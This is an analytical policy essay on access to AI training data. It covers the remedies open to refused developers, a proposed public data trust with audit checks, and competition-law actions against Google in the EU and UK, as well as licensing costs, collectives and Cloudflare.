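Hardly any of these protections would help an AI developer if a website refused it access. The Digital Services Act protects users whose own material a platform restricts, not companies that want to copy other people's material. Fair banking rules cover only financial services. A newspaper that blocks a crawler therefore owes the developer no notice, reasons or appeal, unless it has promised them in a contract. This is mostly reasonable, since the newspaper is withholding its own work and a large developer can afford lawyers.

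The law on jawboning would matter if officials chose the target. Suppose an attorney general threatened to investigate Reddit unless it stopped licensing posts to a laboratory whose chatbot criticised the president. The laboratory could argue that the government was using Reddit to punish the laboratory for its speech. Its case would be strong if the attorney general boasted about the threat, but weak if Reddit said it had stopped because it wanted a higher price. If the laboratory won, the court could order the attorney general to stop, but Reddit could still refuse to license its posts.

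Companies on a government list of banned buyers, such as the one Dagher proposes for data vendors, can also have only limited rights to challenge their exclusion. The Commerce Department already keeps a similar list for exports, and a company on it can apply for removal. But officials from the agencies that make the list also decide those applications, and Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. A company excluded under a law at least knows who excluded it, but the law does not guarantee it a fair hearing.

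The Digital Services Act gives better protection to researchers who want internal data from very large platforms. They apply to a national regulator, and it, rather than the platform, decides whether the project qualifies. The platform can ask for changes to the request only if it does not have the data, or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. However, the research must concern risks that the platforms pose to people in the EU, so the system would not help a linguist compiling a dictionary or the scientists whom GISAID cut off.

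The people described in the data are more likely to object when a holder grants access than when it refuses. If a forum licenses old posts about a user's illness, an appeal system for rejected developers does not help that user. European data protection law lets her ask what the forum holds, object to some uses and complain to a regulator without paying a lawyer. Americans have no equivalent federal law. Boulos adds that laws against discrimination do not help when a platform refuses everyone's software equally. He points to the proposed ACCESS Act, which would make large platforms give outside software a way to evaluate and sometimes remove a user's data.

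### A public data trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes taking these decisions away from companies and giving them to a national public trust, which would control commercial developers' access to training data. A trust that held most of the useful data could negotiate for everyone, whereas one person who withholds a few posts has no bargaining power because the model will be just as good without them.

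The trust would have a board with a legal duty to act for the public. It would collect web pages, as Common Crawl does, and add material that crawlers cannot reach, including work by paid data annotators. Platform users could choose to transfer their data, or the government could make the platforms hand it over. In return for data, developers would pay a share of their revenue and accept conditions such as outside audits and limits on access to their models. If a company with $10 billion in revenue paid 1%, the trust would receive $100 million. That is about 33 cents for each of 300 million Americans, which helps explain why Chan and colleagues prefer funds that give grants to artists and other contributors.

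The plan depends on stopping developers from using other data. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping would be infeasible and would harm researchers and archives, so they rely on checks and incentives. Developers would first agree to use only the trust's data. The trust would then check in three ways:

1. It would hide secret pairs of questions and answers in the data and test whether the finished model had learned them. This resembles a canary token.
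2. It would rerun parts of the training from saved copies of the model, to look for signs that the developer had used other data.
3. It would ask the company that supplies the developer's computers to confirm that the model in use was the one the trust had checked.

The first check alone cannot detect extra data, because a developer could train on its own data as well as the trust's. Chan and colleagues admit that they do not know whether any method of hiding the pairs would meet all their requirements, and that the second check has no formal guarantee of security. The third fails if the developer runs the model on its own computers and keeps the parameters private. Chan and colleagues also expect the trust to lose bargaining power as synthetic data improves, which was a reason to start early. Three years later, developers have large stocks of old data and generate much of their new training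 data themselves, so a trust founded now would have less to offer them.

A more basic objection is that the trust would give the state a new chokepoint. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government might force the trust to supply private data for a model used by its intelligence services, or to remove politically inconvenient facts from the training data. Any developer that relied on the trust would then build the omission into its model. Techdirt's *Every Despot Needs A Chokepoint* argues more generally that chokepoints attract both companies that want money and governments that want obedience. Bondi had to press only one company to stop new downloads of ICEBlock on almost every iPhone in the country.

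Chan and colleagues would make the trust independent in the way central banks are, and let it keep part of its royalties so that it did not need government money. They would also require disclosure of funding and strict conflict-of-interest rules, because developers would have good reason to lobby the board. These protections are sensible, but a central bank mostly sets interest rates for everyone, whereas the trust would decide which companies could have data and what the data contained. Governments would have a stronger reason to interfere with those decisions.

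Public control has one legal advantage over private discretion. A US trust would be part of the government, so the First Amendment would bar it from refusing a developer because of its opinions, whereas a newspaper or Reddit can refuse for that reason today. To use that protection, a developer would need to know why the trust had refused it and be able to challenge the refusal in a court or tribunal. Chan and colleagues leave the details of governance to later work. A workable trust would have to publish the reasons for its decisions and let an independent body hear appeals, including from people who want their own data removed.

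## Effects on competition

Enforcement through gatekeepers works best when an activity depends on a few suppliers, while competition law tries to make suppliers more numerous. Suppose n suppliers decide independently, and each refuses a certain customer with probability q. The customer loses access only if all of them refuse:

chance of losing access = qⁿ

If each supplier has a 90% chance of refusing a customer, independently of the others, the customer is shut out 81% of the time when there are two suppliers, 35% when there are ten, and 12% when there are twenty. Having more suppliers therefore makes it harder to stop a counterfeiter, but it also makes it easier for a game developer whose bank has wrongly dropped her to find another.

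Suppliers don't always decide independently. There are many acquiring banks, but Visa and Mastercard write rules for all of them. A law can also bind every supplier to the same rules, so a government willing to legislate can have both competition and reliable refusals.

Private firms that try to get the same result by agreement may break antitrust law. In 1941 the US Supreme Court upheld an order against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell dresses to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The Guild argued that copying was wrong, but the Court held that this did not excuse the boycott. Newspapers that jointly refused to license their articles to a laboratory until it made its chatbot safer would have a more public-spirited purpose, but they would still be competitors agreeing to refuse a customer, and a court might treat them the same way.

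### Opening the app stores

Apple bans pornography from its own app store. In February 2025 AltStore PAL, one of the rival stores that EU law obliges Apple to allow, began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography sites. Apple said that such apps put children at risk, but it did not apply its content rules when it checked apps for rival stores. Rival stores gave makers of lawful adult apps an outlet, but they also removed some protection for anyone who relies on Apple's rules to keep "nudify" apps off iPhones, since any rival store that screens apps poorly could distribute one.

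Britain has so far taken a milder approach. Apple and Google made voluntary commitments in February 2026 to be more open about how they review and rank apps, according to *The Tiger Awakes*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. In June the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began consulting on "steering", which would let developers deal with their customers outside the stores. Steering would give the stores less control over a developer's income, but they could still remove the app.

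In July 2026, the EU ordered Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI services, as Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reported. The Digital Markets Act still lets Google take measures strictly necessary to protect the operating system. Google can therefore deny access to a dangerous assistant, but it has to justify the decision.

### Why refusals favour large developers

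A developer that collected web pages before 2023 has text from many sites that have since blocked AI crawlers. A new developer has to find an old public copy of that text, pay for access, or do without it.

Reported prices for licensed data are high. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) puts Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI at $60 million each. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. If the Reddit figure is annual, as other reports of the Google deal say, a developer would pay at least $130 million a year for all three sources at these prices. The budgets in the table are invented.

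| Developer's annual budget | One $60 million licence | All three sources, $130 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.3% | 0.65% |
| $1 billion | 6% | 13% |
| $100 million | 60% | 130% |

Legal costs can keep a seller from offering a small developer a lower price, even though another copy of the data costs almost nothing. If lawyers cost the seller $100,000 per contract, it would lose money on a $50,000 deal. Radsch notes that the deals are also confidential, so publishers cannot compare terms, and a small developer presumably cannot find out what others pay either.

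Large developers such as Microsoft and Google also promise to cover copyright claims against business customers who use their AI products. A start-up cannot credibly make that promise, so a cautious customer may choose Microsoft even if the start-up was more careful about getting permission to use data. Radsch calls this protection an anticompetitive weapon. That description is a little unfair, since customers want the protection, but only a rich company can offer it.

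Small developers can still compete, since Fan and colleagues found that models trained without the sites that refuse AI crawlers lost little general knowledge. The fees matter more to developers whose products need current news or new forum posts.

### Exclusive deals

An exclusive licence would be a more serious barrier than a high fee, because rivals could not buy the data at any price. Radsch reviewed public information on licensing deals and found that exclusivity between a data holder and an AI developer is "extraordinarily rare". Radsch accepts that licensed data is unlikely to determine which AI developers win while exclusive deals remain this rare.

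Radsch is concerned about deals that have a similar effect even though their terms don't state it. A publisher may receive part of its payment as credits for the developer's AI tools or cloud computing, which makes it expensive to leave. Reddit's licence came with a commitment to use Google's cloud service. In 2024 Reddit also blocked other search engines' crawlers, so for a time only Google could show its new posts.

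Reddit said that the block was unrelated to the Google deal, and that some search engines would not make enforceable promises about using Reddit posts for AI. This is plausible. A data holder can set a reasonable condition, including one about safety, and still give one company an exclusive supply if only that company accepts it.

### Google as data holder and developer

Google trains its own models, collects other people's pages for its search engine, and owns YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. According to the European Commission, as quoted by DW, Google does not let creators upload videos "without allowing Google to use such data", while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on them. Since December 2024 creators have been able to permit training by outside companies they choose, but they cannot refuse Google.

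Other companies are in a similar position on a smaller scale. Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and X supplies posts to xAI for Grok while restricting what outsiders can collect.

A company that sells AI models is hard to believe when it refuses data to a rival on safety grounds. Google, for example, could tell a rival that it was withholding YouTube videos because the rival's software made fake nudes. Google would profit from the refusal whether or not the accusation was true, and a regulator would have trouble telling whether it acted for safety or for profit. A hospital or virus database operator that does not sell AI models would be easier to believe.

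### The European Commission's investigation

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. Its *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes suspicions that Google is imposing unfair terms on publishers and video creators, and that it is giving itself privileged access to their material, which would disadvantage rival developers. Google allegedly uses publishers' articles in AI answers without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025).

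The two suspicions point to remedies that could conflict. Allowing creators to refuse Google would reduce the number of developers with access to their videos, while requiring Google to open YouTube to rivals would increase it. A creator who wants nobody to train on her work would therefore support the first remedy but oppose the second.

The case moved slowly through 2026. In September the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out from AI search features and what commercial factors would influence them (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Formal charges were still possible. On 29 October five French publishing and digital marketing groups announced their own complaint, with evidence gathered since 22 July, when France got Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries above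 the search results. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups' public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet judge the harm. The investigation was still open at the time of the complaint, and a fine could reach 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

In August a French press association tried another route, asking the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In July the EU had fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act over nine of its search services. The decision did not cover AI Overviews, so it did not help publishers with AI answers (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

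### Britain's rules for Google Search

Britain acted sooner because its law lets the CMA set rules for a powerful company without first proving that the company broke the law. The CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, and on 3 June 2026 it imposed the rules in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

In the UK, Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers in search, and from training and fine-tuning, without ranking them lower in ordinary results. It must also credit publishers clearly in those answers and tell them how often people see and click on their material there. Most of these duties were due to take effect in early December 2026, but Google has until early March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will offer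 the controls worldwide.

The requirement does not fully protect a publisher that wants to keep its work out of Google's models. Google does not have to remove articles from models it has already trained. It cannot pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the same pages. The CMA reasoned that anyone can use those datasets. That makes sense as competition policy, since it would be odd to bar only Google, but it means Google can still use old copies of pages from a publisher that has opted out.

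The opt-out may also do little to increase publishers' bargaining power. A newspaper that withholds a story loses its link at the top of the page, while Google summarises the same story from other newspapers. Several respondents told the CMA that publishers might feel unable to opt out for this reason.

Some of them wanted the regulator to set payment terms. In January 2026, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* that it planned to wait twelve months before deciding whether to intervene on terms. In July its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee that the CMA was ready to bring forward work on payment if the controls did not secure a fair exchange.

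Google complained that parts of the proposal could restrict it more heavily than its close AI rivals. They could, and that is largely the purpose of the designation, because Google, unlike OpenAI, can threaten to remove a newspaper from its search results.

### Power that accumulates across markets

A developer can combine data from several markets. Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, thinks regulators overlook this because they usually define one market, such as general search, and ask whether one company dominates it. Radsch distinguishes four kinds of data: data from a company's own products and users, licensed data, data taken from the public web, and synthetic data.

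Google's search engine, AI models and other products might reinforce one another. The search engine records what people ask and which results they choose. Google can use those records to improve its models, then put the models into search and other products, where people's reactions supply more data. Google also decides how far publishers can withdraw from this process. Separate investigations of search and online video would cover rival search engines and video sites, but not necessarily what Google gains by training one model on data from both.

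Radsch's main example is the US case against Google. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, and in 2025 ordered remedies that dealt mostly with distribution. Radsch argues that the court did not meaningfully address how the monopoly had helped Google in AI. That is overstated, because the order also bars exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app and requires Google to share some search data with competitors. But it does not cover YouTube or the models Google has already trained, so a narrower version of the criticism holds.

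The theory's main weakness is that Radsch does not measure how much a model improves when a developer combines these kinds of data. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank sceptical of such regulation, argues in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* that if large platforms could easily turn their data into dominance in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would have been unlikely to rise as they did. It adds that data is becoming more abundant, and that smaller datasets and synthetic data reduce the need for a platform's private records.

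OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that a developer did not need to own a search engine, but weaker evidence about today's entrants, because both companies began collecting data while most of the web was still open to them. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, supports ICLE's argument better, though it may have relied partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

Radsch replies to the point about synthetic data that developers need a good model to generate it, and that good models have so far needed large amounts of real data. But Radsch's definition of synthetic data excludes synthetic mathematics and data from rule-based simulations. These are close to the material that developers now produce through trial and error, for which a small company's main problem is the price of computing power.

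### Collective licences and new chokepoints

Licensing could also help small developers if they did not have to negotiate every deal separately. If 50 developers each want articles from 1,000 publishers, they need 50,000 contracts, but only 1,050 if everyone deals with one collective. The collective can also charge a share of revenue. At 1%, a start-up with $5 million in revenue pays $50,000 and a company with $10 billion pays $100 million. Small publishers benefit too, because large developers would not otherwise approach them.

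Several organisations have begun to build such systems. The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit and Yahoo, offers websites standard licence terms for AI and plans to negotiate on their behalf. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has developed a licence for training on published works.

A successful collective would itself become a chokepoint, as ASCAP did in American music. ASCAP, which licenses public performances for songwriters, became so important to radio stations that the US government sued it, and since 1941 it has operated under a court settlement. It must now license anyone who applies, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. These terms protect customers such as bar owners from arbitrary treatment, but a collective for AI data under the same terms could not refuse a reckless developer that was willing to pay.

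Cloudflare may become a chokepoint sooner. It controls crawlers' access to many sites, and in July 2026 it announced plans to pay publishers when their material shapes an AI answer, as Constantin reported. A company that controls access and handles payment looks rather like a card network. A start-up whose crawler fails Cloudflare's checks can lose access to a great many sites, even if none of their owners objected to it.

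Cloudflare will not block Googlebot, because its customers need the visitors Google sends them, but it could block an unknown start-up's crawler indefinitely. Intermediaries like Cloudflare therefore have the most power over new developers, the ones competition policy is trying to help.

AI assistants could also become a bottleneck between publishers and readers. ICLE points out that the Digital Markets Act cannot apply to a company solely because of its AI assistant unless the assistant fits one of the Act's existing categories, such as search engines or virtual assistants.

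### Remedies and refusals on safety grounds

Most competition remedies make data easier to get, so they usually make it harder to withhold from a dangerous developer.

| Remedy | What smaller developers gain | What happens to refusals on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discriminatory licence terms | The same terms as larger rivals | A holder can refuse only under a rule that applies to everyone |
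| Separate crawlers for search and training | Google loses its privileged access to websites | Sites can block Google's training crawler and stay in search |
| Data-sharing duties | Data that a rival would not sell them | A holder must supply the data unless the law makes an exception |
| Public datasets | Free data | Nobody can refuse once the data is out |

The case for non-discriminatory terms often rests on a comparison with the early internet. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) names data as one of three chokepoints in AI, along with computing power and models, and argues that new firms need access to it on equal terms, as they once had to internet standards. The comparison suits news articles better than dangerous data, such as measurements of what makes a virus spread. Equal terms can still include safety conditions, such as an independent audit, if every buyer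 faces them. But a $500,000 audit would take 0.5% of a $100 million budget and almost nothing from a $20 billion one, so a safety condition can become another fixed fee that weighs more on small developers. A government could avoid this by paying for their audits.

Separate crawlers would help competition and strengthen refusals. The CMA thought separation would be about as effective as better controls, but more expensive. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, so total crawling would rise by about half if Google ran a second crawler that visited the same pages equally often. This is an upper estimate because many sites would block the second crawler. Publishers disputed the cost. Microsoft, which also runs a mixed-use crawler, agreed with Google that separation would be disproportionate.

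The CMA also doubted that separation would be easier to police, since Google would still hold a search copy of every page and someone would have to check that it wasn't used for training. The CMA is right about Google's internal systems. But a publisher that wants to withdraw from both search and training could verify two refusals in its own logs, instead of the one it can verify today.

Data-sharing duties differ in how much choice they leave. The EU's order puts the duty on Google. Britain's version, described in the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026), makes Google supply tools for moving a person's search history to another company, but only when that person has authorised it. The US search order has a test that could usefully be copied elsewhere. A competitor qualifies for Google's data only if it meets security standards, accepts regular audits and poses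 no risk to national security. This excludes careless or hostile recipients, and Google cannot apply the test alone.

Public datasets are the most generous remedy and the hardest to reverse, though there is little reason to withhold material such as nineteenth-century novels. In 2025 Harvard's library released the text of nearly a million old books, and a group led by the research organisation EleutherAI released eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The group trained two 7-billion-parameter models on its collection, and they performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size. Both were well behind the leading models, but a small developer can start from the same text without paying a licence fee or risking a lawsuit.

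Access to hazardous biological data needs to be restricted, and competition law should rarely prevent this. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would not sell AI models, so it would gain nothing by excluding a particular company. It could also approve small laboratories and Google on the same terms.
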